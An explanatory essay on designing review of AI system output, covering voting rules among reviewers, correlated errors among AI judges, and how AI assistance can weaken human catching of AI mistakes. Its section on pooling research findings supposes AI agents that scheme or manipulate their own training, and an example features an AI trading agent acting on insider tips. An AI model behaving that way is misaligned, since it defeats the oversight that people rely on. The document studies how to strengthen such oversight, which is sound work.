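Suppose a clerk carries out the panel's decisions and does the opposite 2% of the time. The office's misses rise from 5 to 6, and its false alarms from 27 to 45. Adding reviewers cannot bring either error rate below 2%, because the result is no more reliable than the last component to handle it. An office with a large panel and an error-prone release procedure would do better to spend its money on improving the procedure.

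Errors also build up when the output of one vote becomes the input of the next. Von Neumann showed that repeated voting can hold them down only if ε is below one sixth. With ε at 8%, the error rate settles at about 10%. With ε at one sixth or above, it drifts towards 50%. These figures apply where every vote combines three independent inputs that should agree. Von Neumann's proof that this method could protect any network needed a much stricter limit of 0.73%.

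Von Neumann removed the last component so that no single failure could change the result. In his scheme, called multiplexing, a bundle of lines carries each message, which counts as "yes" if at least 93% of the lines are active and "no" if at most 7% are. But he estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000 copies of everything to run for eight hours between errors, which he considered impractical with the technology of the day. A review office couldn't afford that much duplication either.

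### Hierarchies, polyarchies and spare parts

Economists have studied the other two rules as ways of organising firms and whole economies. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared hierarchies, in which a project must win approval at every level, with polyarchies, in which any of several decision makers can accept it. Start-up funding resembles a polyarchy, because a founder whom one investor turns down can go to another. A company where any manager in the chain can stop a project is a hierarchy. The structure affects how individual errors combine and also which errors individuals make, as when reviewers become more lenient because they know a colleague must also approve.

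Political scientists came to the subject through a dispute about whether duplication and overlap in government are wasteful. Martin Landau defended some of both in a 1969 article in *Public Administration Review*. He began with a flight on an airliner that landed safely with a damaged rudder. The pilot explained that he had used other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau attributed the reliability of airliners to this redundancy, meaning extra parts that can take over when others fail.

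Landau also thought that redundancy helps an organisation notice its mistakes. In a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he wrote that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. In the review office, nobody can tell from a single reviewer's 1,000 verdicts which ones are wrong. If two reviewers read every proposal, they disagree on 187, and one of them must be wrong about each of those.

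To miss fewer bad proposals, an office needs to let each reviewer block a proposal alone. The comparison with an aircraft can mislead here, since backup controls protect against a failure to act by letting the plane fly if at least one of them works. An office that copied this arrangement for approvals would let either reviewer approve a proposal, and would pass more bad ones.

*Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extended Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error and applied it to NASA before and after the 1986 shuttle loss. NASA can err by launching an unsafe shuttle or by grounding a safe one. Requiring an extra signature makes unsafe launches rarer and mistaken groundings more common, while adding an alternative route to approval does the reverse. It therefore makes little sense to call an agency's structure reliable without saying which of these errors it prevents.

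Agencies also face political pressure over both errors. Heimann's 1997 book *Acceptable Risks* compares NASA with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its handling of new AIDS drugs. Politicians tell such agencies not to hold up valuable technology and to prevent major accidents. An agency that has just had a disaster is likely to require more signatures. After a few years without a disaster, people notice the delays more than the accidents that didn't happen, and the signatures start to look wasteful.

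### Choosing a rule by the cost of each mistake

An office can avoid some of this swinging back and forth by deciding how many false alarms it would accept to prevent one miss. If three reviewers read all 1,000 proposals, their votes sort them into four piles, with these average contents:

| Approvals | Bad proposals | Good proposals | Good proposals for each bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 693 | about 1,700 |
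| 2 | 4.8 | 231 | 48 |
| 1 | 19.2 | 26 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 25.6 | 1 | 0.04 |

Majority rule releases proposals with two or three approvals. Requiring unanimous approval holds back those with two, which stops about 5 more bad proposals than majority rule but blocks 231 more good ones. That is worthwhile only if releasing a bad proposal does more than 48 times the harm of blocking a good one. Letting any one reviewer approve also releases proposals with a single approval, which makes sense only if releasing a bad proposal does less than about 1.3 times the harm of blocking a good one.

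For these reviewers, majority rule is therefore best at any cost from 1.3 to 48. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a note on Sah and Stiglitz's two structures, also found that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually suboptimal. A firm might reasonably let any one reviewer approve a small refund, if a mistaken refund costs it about as much as an annoyed customer, while a hospital might reasonably require all three to approve changes to its dosing software.

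The cut-offs depend on how common bad proposals are. If the AI system improved until only 5 proposals in 1,000 were bad, with the same reviewers, the range for majority rule would run from about 14 to about 500. A unanimity rule that suited the old system could then cause far more loss than it prevented. The reverse holds if the new system makes fewer but much more harmful mistakes, so whenever the system changes, the office has to reconsider both how often proposals are bad and how much harm the bad ones do.

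The best arrangement also depends on how much of the reviewers' time it takes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weighed the benefit of more evaluation against its cost, and worked out the best size for each type of organisation and the best level of consensus for a committee. In the review office, moving from one reviewer to a majority of three takes 1,187 more readings and avoids about 5 misses and 68 false alarms. The extra work is probably too much for refunds of a few dollars, but justified for changes to a payment system.

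### When reviewers rely on each other

All these figures assume that reviewers work as carefully in a group as they do alone. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, many experts called for more guards at US nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make the facilities less secure. One reason he gave was social shirking, in which people become less reliable because they expect others to do the job. Psychologists have documented a related pattern, the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

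Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, gives the numbers behind Sagan's illustration. In it, a guard working alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards stop 84% of attacks, three stop 83%, four stop 76%, barely more than one guard alone, and six stop none.

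As Bunn pointed out, this result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If each additional guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the group's performance climbs to about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any realistic number of guards. Bunn thought multiplication was more plausible than subtraction, because experienced operators around the world employ large guard forces. That is fairly weak evidence, since the operators may never have tested whether the extra guards help. Bunn acknowledged that no public data showed how strong the effect was.

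Colleagues can also make people more effective. Guards at some US nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues to have a chance of winning, they might stay and fight. Similarly, a reviewer who wouldn't dare to hold up a release alone might do so if a second reviewer could also object.

George Apostolakis, an expert on nuclear risk, gave a different reply in *Redundancy and nuclear security* (2004). He considered redundancy of little relevance to guarding nuclear sites. According to Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, Apostolakis doubted that an extra guard counts as a redundant part, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job alone. This reply is of little help with reviewers, because each can usually read and judge a proposal alone and so can easily leave the work to the others.

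Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation in which managers keep hiring guards as long as security seems too low. Shirking wasted much of the money but did not by itself make the site less safe. Security fell when the new guards included infiltrators, who can defeat the whole force at once, and shirking made that problem worse. The simulation shows how these mechanisms could interact, but its results also depend on how strong Ghaffarzadegan assumed each one to be.

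Sagan also discussed overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. If the team running the AI system knows that three people will check its proposals, it may send them rougher work. If the share of bad proposals then doubled from 5% to 10%, a majority vote of the three would pass about 10 bad ones, as many as the single reviewer passed when the share was 5%.

How much reviewers can slacken before having several of them stops helping depends on the office's approval rule. If two reviewers must both approve, each one's catch rate could fall from 80% to about 55% before the pair missed more bad proposals than one reviewer who still caught 80%. With a majority of three, the limit is about 71%, because two careless reviewers can outvote a careful one. The second reviewer in a chain is probably the most likely to slacken, since a colleague has already approved every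 proposal that arrives. The office could reduce the temptation by not telling reviewers whether anyone else has read or will read a proposal.

Bunn wanted to settle the argument with data from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already carried out, using weapons like those in laser tag. A review office could run a cheaper version by planting bad proposals. It would give some to people who believe they are the only reviewer and others to people who know a colleague will also check, then compare the catch rates. The guards knew when a mock attack was taking place, which probably kept them from shirking, so the office should mix the planted proposals into ordinary work unannounced.

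## Shared errors, and how much independence reviewers really have

Two reviewers who learned from the same material or read the same misleading summary tend to miss the same bad proposals, so the second review helps least when the first has failed.

The error correlation *r* measures how far two reviewers' mistakes coincide. Give each reviewer a 1 for every bad proposal missed and a 0 for every one caught; *r* is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. It is 0 if the reviewers err independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same proposals. If each has miss rate *p*, the covariance of the lists is the share of bad proposals that both miss, minus *p*², and the variance of each list is *p*(1 − *p*). Correlation is covariance divided by variance, so both reviewers miss a bad proposal with probability

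*p*² + *r p*(1 − *p*).

With a miss rate of 20% and *r* of 0.5, both reviewers miss 12% of bad proposals, compared with 4% if they were independent. If both must approve, 6 of the office's 50 bad proposals get through instead of 2. The table assumes that false alarms are correlated to the same degree.

| Error correlation *r* | Bad proposals passed (of 50) | Good proposals blocked (of 950) | Disagreements |
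|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 180 | 187 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 159 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 138 | 94 |
| 1 | 10 | 95 | 0 |

As *r* rises, the pair behaves more like one reviewer. Misses go up, but false alarms go down, because reviewers who object to the same good proposals block fewer of them in total. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) gives the general rule that shared errors do more damage where harm requires everyone to be wrong, and less where one person's mistake is enough to cause it.

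Managers could easily misread the last column. At *r* = 0.5, shared errors halve the disagreements that would reveal mistakes, so a manager who took fewer disagreements as a sign of good reviewing would think better of the pair that lets more bad proposals through.

For reviewers with different miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the more general formula

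*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The share of bad outputs that two reviewers both miss can't exceed the share that the better reviewer misses alone. If one reviewer misses 10% of bad outputs and the other misses 5%, then 0.5% get past both when their errors are independent, and 5% do when the first reviewer also misses everything the second one misses. The number of bad outputs that get past both can therefore vary tenfold even if each reviewer's accuracy stays the same.

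With three or more reviewers, even knowing the correlation between every pair isn't enough to predict how often a majority vote will fail. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of bad proposals, with *r* = 0.5 between every two of them. If one reviewer or all three sometimes miss a proposal, but exactly two never do, a majority vote passes 6 of the 50 bad proposals. If two or three sometimes miss one, but a single reviewer never does so alone, the vote passes 14, more than the 10 that one reviewer would pass. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves more generally that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails together.

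### The effective number of reviewers

Some reviewers give estimates instead of verdicts, for example the probability that a proposal will cause harm, and the office averages them. If *n* estimates have equal variance σ² and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. With independent estimates it would be σ²/*n*. The group is therefore worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

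independent reviewers. The formula comes from survey research, where Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits it to the statistician Leslie Kish. However large the group becomes, its effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*.

Three AI forecasters correlated at 0.77 are worth 3/2.54, or about 1.2, independent ones. Spiro (2026) measured that correlation in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three models are now old. They come from different companies, yet their pairwise correlations were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. Some of the models might have seen the outcomes in training, so Spiro also dropped the 27% of questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The mean correlation on the remaining questions was 0.78.

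Kohli tested a panel of nine AI judges (models that grade or label other material) from seven developers. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had already labelled. Their mean error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. When simulated judges had the same individual error patterns but erred independently, the majority was right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

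Even complete agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

Adding many more judges changes little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same kinds of task and again got about two effective votes on right-or-wrong judgements. When the researchers compared the spread of the panel's answers with the spread of human answers, the same panel was equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 independent people. An effective number calculated for one question therefore can't be carried over to another.

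A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, ran 21 judge configurations that were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and the panel still beat every individual judge. But on two of Kohli's three main datasets, the best judge was clearly better than the panel. An office can use the best judge instead of a panel only if it knows which judge that is, and it needs a set of cases with known answers to find out.

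### More capable models and the errors they have left

Most of the evidence suggests that models' mistakes overlap more as the models improve, so the problem of shared errors is unlikely to shrink by itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured similarity as (*c* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *c* is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each chose according to its own probabilities, and *e* is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. A score of zero means two models agree no more than their accuracy would predict. The researchers grouped models by ability, compared each with others in its group from different developers, and found that similarity rose with ability.

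Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard the figure was 60%, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on another it was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for shared company and architecture.

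Beaumaster and Schrater studied newer models on a task that is closer to oversight because it involves working out what somebody else is doing. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players give each other hints. Five language models read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred which of two hint conventions each player was using. For players who had received a hint, and so had given some evidence, the error rate fell from 32% with GPT-5.4-mini to 11% with Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that three copies of a model were all wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. If their errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%.

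The better model eliminated the errors its copies made at random but not the ones they all made. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player who had received a hint, the other three copies did so too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. At maximum reasoning effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens (the units of text a model produces) but was no more accurate on these players. An office that upgrades its AI reviewer can expect fewer misses, but little benefit from using three copies of the new reviewer instead of one.

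A reviewer can also share errors with the system it reviews, and a judge that would have made the same mistake will mark it as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key, and judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a Llama model at 67%, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

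### Figures that cannot be compared

These studies measure different things, so their numbers should not be ranked by size or all put into the same formula. Kohli, *SynthAVE* and Gorbett and colleagues correlate right-or-wrong scores, which is what the two-reviewer formula needs. Only Gorbett and colleagues restrict the calculation to false claims, the equivalent of bad proposals. The 60% from Kim and colleagues does not measure how often two models are wrong at once. It also does not apply to reviewers who can only approve or block, because two such reviewers always give the same answer when both are wrong.

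Spiro measures error as the gap between a forecast and the outcome (0 or 1), then correlates these errors between forecasters. Part of every gap comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 correlation with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but takes the human range from earlier research, so the real difference may be smaller.

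Researchers also disagree about what counts as a shared error. Some questions are hard enough that two unrelated models will both fail on them. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used and let each question have its own difficulty. Most of the excess correlation shrank, and some turned slightly negative. But the researchers had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot that every model shares looks like a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation almost disappeared, and it came back as they added models from other companies. They conclude that they can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

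Kohli used a separate measure of difficulty for people, the disagreement among the 100 human labellers, and found that it explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. In the Hanabi study, a statistical model that included only difficulty and accuracy accounted for all of GPT-5.4-mini's joint failures, but Opus 5.5 had 1.66 times as many joint failures as the statistical model predicted.

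Two reviewers may miss the same bad proposals because the proposals are hard to judge or because the reviewers share a training set. The reason doesn't change how many get through or how much harm they do, but it matters when choosing a remedy. A different AI model may catch an error that comes from training, but a case that is hard for every model calls for better evidence or more time.

Chen avoids the dispute by counting joint failures directly. In a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The rate predicted from pairwise correlations was about 2.3%. Voting among the models or choosing between them can't produce a right answer that none of them gave, so no such combination could have scored above 94.8%. Because the count is small, the true rate of joint failure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

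### Pooling research findings

A company deciding whether to release an AI system usually combines many test results instead of counting votes, but those results can also share errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of ten research papers written by one generation of AI agents, each with some evidence that the next generation is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Together, the papers make scheming look very unlikely if they are independent, but if they all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, an error in that theory could undermine all ten.

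Some invented numbers show the size of the error. Suppose the odds that the new system schemes start out even, and each paper halves them. Ten independent papers bring the probability down to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers provide no evidence and the probability returns to 50%. The overall probability is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. A hundred more papers built on the theory would leave it at about 5%, but one good test of the theory could change it a lot.

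This can happen even if no single paper contains a mistake. The agents share weights, training data and the biases of whatever rewarded them in training. The people who check the papers share biases too, and the research relies on common methods. A group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated, so comparing papers in pairs won't find every dependency. Dependencies can also change suddenly. If the new generation learns to manipulate its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't loses its value at once.

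The paper mentions two ways to reduce the problem. One, from the engineering of safety-critical systems, is to draw an explicit network of which conclusions depend on which assumptions, though this covers only dependencies someone has thought of. The other is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies that people can check properly. This leaves fewer correlations to model but requires more trust in the agent. Neither method has yet solved the problem for AI safety assessments.

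### Reviewers from different developers

Using models from several companies reduces shared errors less than one would hope. In *SynthAVE* the mean error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller gap, and the three most correlated pairs of judges in that panel each combined models from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's effective number of independent judges from 2.2 to 1.9.

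Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, on true and false claims from five datasets. With one method of reading the models' judgements, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. This is because, in the formula, shared misses depend on each reviewer's miss rate as well as the correlation. In the review office, the same cut in correlation would reduce the bad proposals that pass both reviewers from 4.9 to 4.1. Reducing each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 15%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce them to 3.4.

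Measured errors are a better guide to reviewers' independence than company names. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, while the models they replaced ranked in the top six. The strong models had been making many of the same errors, so the swaps raised the measured diversity of errors by 25% to 56%, and panel accuracy still rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

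A review office could choose its pairs in the same way by planting known bad proposals and counting how many get past both reviewers. It would need a fair number of them, because with 40, a pair with *r* = 0.5 would jointly miss about 5 and an independent pair about 2, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. With 200, the pairs would miss about 24 and 8.

When nobody knows the right answers, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each reviewer about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If two reviewers each accept both the claim and its opposite, they share at least one error, whichever is true. Counting such cases gives a minimum for their shared errors. The method can't detect the errors they share when they consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

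### Different information and different methods

Beaumaster and Schrater also studied human forecasters in a large tournament, the Good Judgment Project. After adjusting for question difficulty and individual accuracy, they found that people with the same training shared no more errors than people with different training. Teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than forecasters on different teams. People may not have been assigned to teams at random, so seeing each other's forecasts may not be the cause. Still, it takes little effort to hide one reviewer's verdict from the next, and to give the second reviewer the agent's raw logs instead of the summary that the first one read.

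Rewording the instructions is a weak substitute for different information. Kohli tried new wording, a reversed order of answers and more randomness in the models' output, but the effective number of independent judges barely changed. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9.

Using different methods to review claims has a mixed record. Some researchers hope to catch errors by reading a model's internal activity, which may represent information that the model doesn't write. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models that answered in text with pairs of probes, which are simple classifiers trained on that activity. With overall acceptance rates equalised, pairs of text models jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims and pairs of probes 9.1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, as their errors were at least as correlated as the text models'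 (0.28 against 0.25). The comparison also favoured the probes because they had learned from labelled examples. Pairing a text model with a probe would test mixed methods more directly.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested a mixture of ordinary AI judges and decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On the cases where the decision model Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a second judge improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Some of the answers counted as errors may have been right, since Jev and the ordinary judges mostly gave lower marks than the human raters, who perhaps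 followed unwritten conventions. The second decision model in the study was an adapted language model, so its method differed less from that of the ordinary judges than it appeared to.

A review method is more likely to catch errors that another method missed if it uses different evidence. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who read and tried out the code found some of the silent defects that the supplied tests had missed. Tests and readers missed different defects because a test runs the code on particular inputs, while a reader can consider what the code is meant to do.

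### Human reviewers

Panels of people appear to be more independent than panels of AI models. Kohli estimates that ten human labellers were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, while nine models on the same tasks were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. The human estimate uses labels drawn at random from the whole crowd, as if its members were interchangeable, so a panel of colleagues with the same training and the same manager could be less independent.

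People also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Beaumaster and Schrater found that three people were all wrong 2.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent when judging emotions in video clips or forecasting events, and 39 times as often when labelling small images. Among the most accurate tenth of forecasters, three were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. The best human reviewers, like the best models, are therefore left mostly with mistakes that their peers also make.

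Adding a person to a group of AI reviewers is most useful if the person makes mistakes on different cases than the AIs do. That advantage is easily lost if the person sees the AI's verdict first and tends to accept it, because the person then repeats the AI's errors and adds little independent judgment.

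## Combining human and AI judgement on the same case

When a person and an AI system judge the same case, the combination achieves complementarity if it is more accurate than the better of the two alone. Many combinations beat the person but not the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments and found that combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that this shortfall averaged 0.23 standard deviations. Compared with the better of the two, combinations gained 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI was better.

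Complementarity requires that the person and the AI make different mistakes and that there is some way to tell which of them to trust on each case. The first condition does not help without the second. Suppose an office accepts any answer on which the two agree and tosses a coin when they disagree. It is right whenever both are right, plus half the time they disagree, so its accuracy is exactly the average of theirs. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) point out in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that this holds however little the person's errors overlap with the AI's.

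### Opportunity and risk

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, turn the two conditions into quantities that an office can measure. For each case, let *A* be 1 if the AI's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *H* be the same for the human answer. The opportunity Ω and the risk *R* are

Ω = Pr(*H* = 1, *A* = 0) and *R* = Pr(*H* = 0, *A* = 1).

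Replacing the AI's answer with the person's corrects a mistake on the cases in Ω and introduces one on the cases in *R*. A perfect chooser, who picks the right answer whenever either source has it, scores Pr(*A* = 1) + Ω and beats the better source by the smaller of Ω and *R*. A real method sends only some cases to the person, and changes the AI's accuracy by

Pr(sent, *H* = 1, *A* = 0) − Pr(sent, *H* = 0, *A* = 1).

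It helps only if it sends the person more cases from Ω than from *R*.

Shared errors reduce both Ω and *R*. If *C* is the covariance of the person's and the AI's errors, then Ω = Pr(*H* = 1)Pr(*A* = 0) − *C*, and *R* = Pr(*A* = 1)Pr(*H* = 0) − *C*.

### How much opportunity there is

Shi and colleagues collected 3,957 items from 8 datasets. The tasks included checking facts, deciding whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, and judging whether an AI's message was deceptive. The researchers recruited 416 people online, who made 35,613 judgements. Three people judged each item without help, three with one kind of AI help, and three with another. The researchers treated each group of three as a committee and used its most common answer. The main AI was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the second was Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

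Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so someone who picked the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%. Both were wrong on the other 22.0%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 13.0%, and the same person would have scored 87%.

People's errors still correlated less with the models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's did with Gemini's (0.60). On seven of the eight datasets, unaided committees corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate than the committees overall. Choosing Sonnet's second reviewer by accuracy alone would therefore have meant choosing Gemini, the less useful of the two.

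On the shorter household robot tasks, committees correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that committees accepted. Committees also refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet rightly accepted. An office could let either reviewer refuse an instruction, so it would not need to know whom to trust on each case. Adding the committees' veto to Sonnet's would have stopped those 48 unsafe instructions but also blocked the 15 safe ones. Where unsafe instructions are rarer than in this test set, there would be more false alarms for each unsafe instruction stopped.

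There is probably less to gain from combining human and AI judgement in ordinary work. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks that both people and models often get wrong, and excluded datasets on which a trial model scored 70% or more. They dropped several candidates because models already scored above 95%.

### Help that raises accuracy and weakens oversight

In one kind of help, Sonnet wrote up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale, and people saw them in random order. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

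On items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with the candidate answers. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with the smaller questions. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the items that Sonnet got right and by 11.5 points on the items that Gemini got right.

Overall accuracy hides this change. The table converts the results for Gemini's smaller questions into numbers per 1,000 cases, with slight rounding.

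| Per 1,000 cases | People without help | People with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People right, of the 634 the AI got right | 493 | 565 |
| People right, of the 366 the AI got wrong | 132 | 80 |
| People right in total | 625 | 645 |
| Right with a perfect choice between person and AI | 766 | 714 |

With help, people get 20 more cases right in total and do slightly better than the AI. But they become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Of the 366 cases the AI gets wrong, they now get 286 wrong too, up from 234. A manager who looked only at accuracy would miss this and adopt the help. The overall gain comes from people agreeing with the AI more often when it is right, which adds nothing if the office already has the AI's answer.

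The loss also appeared where misses could be dangerous. When committees judged detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, they missed 10.3% of them without help, 18.8% with candidate answers and 15.1% with the smaller questions. With help, they also became less likely to refuse safe plans.

In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after insider tips and told its manager about the tips. The correct answer was that its message to the manager was not deceptive, and all three unaided people said so. Sonnet presented both answers, with an argument for each, and privately assigned over 80% probability to "deceptive". All three people who saw Sonnet's arguments chose "deceptive", although they were less confident than the unaided group.

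The candidate answers shown to people often included the right one. On the deception dataset, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. Gemini's method was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on a dataset of cultural questions it answered 96% of the smaller questions itself, so people mostly checked its answers.

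These comparisons are observational, because the researchers ran each condition as a separate study and can't show that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people judged the robot tasks without help, compared with 43 who had the smaller questions, so a few careful people could have made the unaided group look better. But the groups with help did worse where the AI was wrong and better where it was right, which suggests that they were following the AI. A less careful group would probably have done worse on every kind of item.

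Each kind of help used only one model, so the results can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. The participants were not specialists, and nobody knows how many looked things up online. The AI helpers had no web search, although on two datasets the models answering alone did. This probably explains much of the 26-point fall in accuracy on factual questions among people who saw candidate answers. The human ratings are not public, so the results are hard to check.

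### Methods for choosing whom to trust

Routing means deciding, case by case, whether to use the person's answer or the AI's. Most methods rely on confidence. One uses whichever answer was given with more confidence. Another uses the AI's answer unless its confidence falls below a threshold, and a third uses both confidence scores to predict how likely each source is to be right. Shi and colleagues tested these methods in 260 configurations that varied the dataset, how confidence was measured and adjusted, and which people were paired with which model. On average, routing scored 0.3 percentage points lower than the better of the two sources alone.

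Hindsight affects this figure in both directions. For each configuration, the researchers counted whichever routing method did best on the test items, which overstates its benefit. But they compared it with whichever source was better on that dataset, which can understate the benefit for an office that doesn't know in advance which source is better. When they pooled all the test items, using the more confident of Sonnet and an unaided committee scored 67.9%, against 67.0% for Sonnet alone. Choosing perfectly between the two would have scored 79.1%.

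The main obstacle is that a model's stated confidence is only loosely related to whether it is right. When one of Sonnet's right answers and one of its wrong answers are picked at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence 73% of the time. The figure for Gemini is 68%, and chance would give 50%. Adjusting the scores to match the model's average accuracy doesn't solve this. A model that is right on 65% of cases and always reports 65% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which cases to send to a person.

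Some routing methods hardly used people's answers. With Gemini, the threshold method chose the human answer on 54 of 3,163 test items. The method that predicted from both scores never chose it, so it missed all 418 mistakes that people could have corrected. In another method, a language model read each question and decided who should answer it, using written rules about what people and AI are good at. This method scored about one point lower on average than the AI alone. It missed many of the same corrections as a method based on how consistently the AI answered. On the three datasets about deception and unsafe actions, both methods missed about 59% of the available human corrections, compared with 3% to 4% on the other five.

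Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, considered people and algorithms that each give well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no questions. They proved that any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into an answer will sometimes be less accurate than both the person and the algorithm, unless it practically always follows the same one. Their result still allows an arrangement in which one party steps in only to correct the other's obvious errors.

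Routing can also change how much oversight humans provide. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) proposes tracking how an expert's reliability changes, for example with fatigue, and giving the AI more cases when the expert becomes less reliable. So far, the method has been tested only on simulated experts. The paper warns that this shift reduces human oversight if the AI is wrong, and recommends that experts keep the power to override the AI.

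### Why other studies found larger or smaller gains

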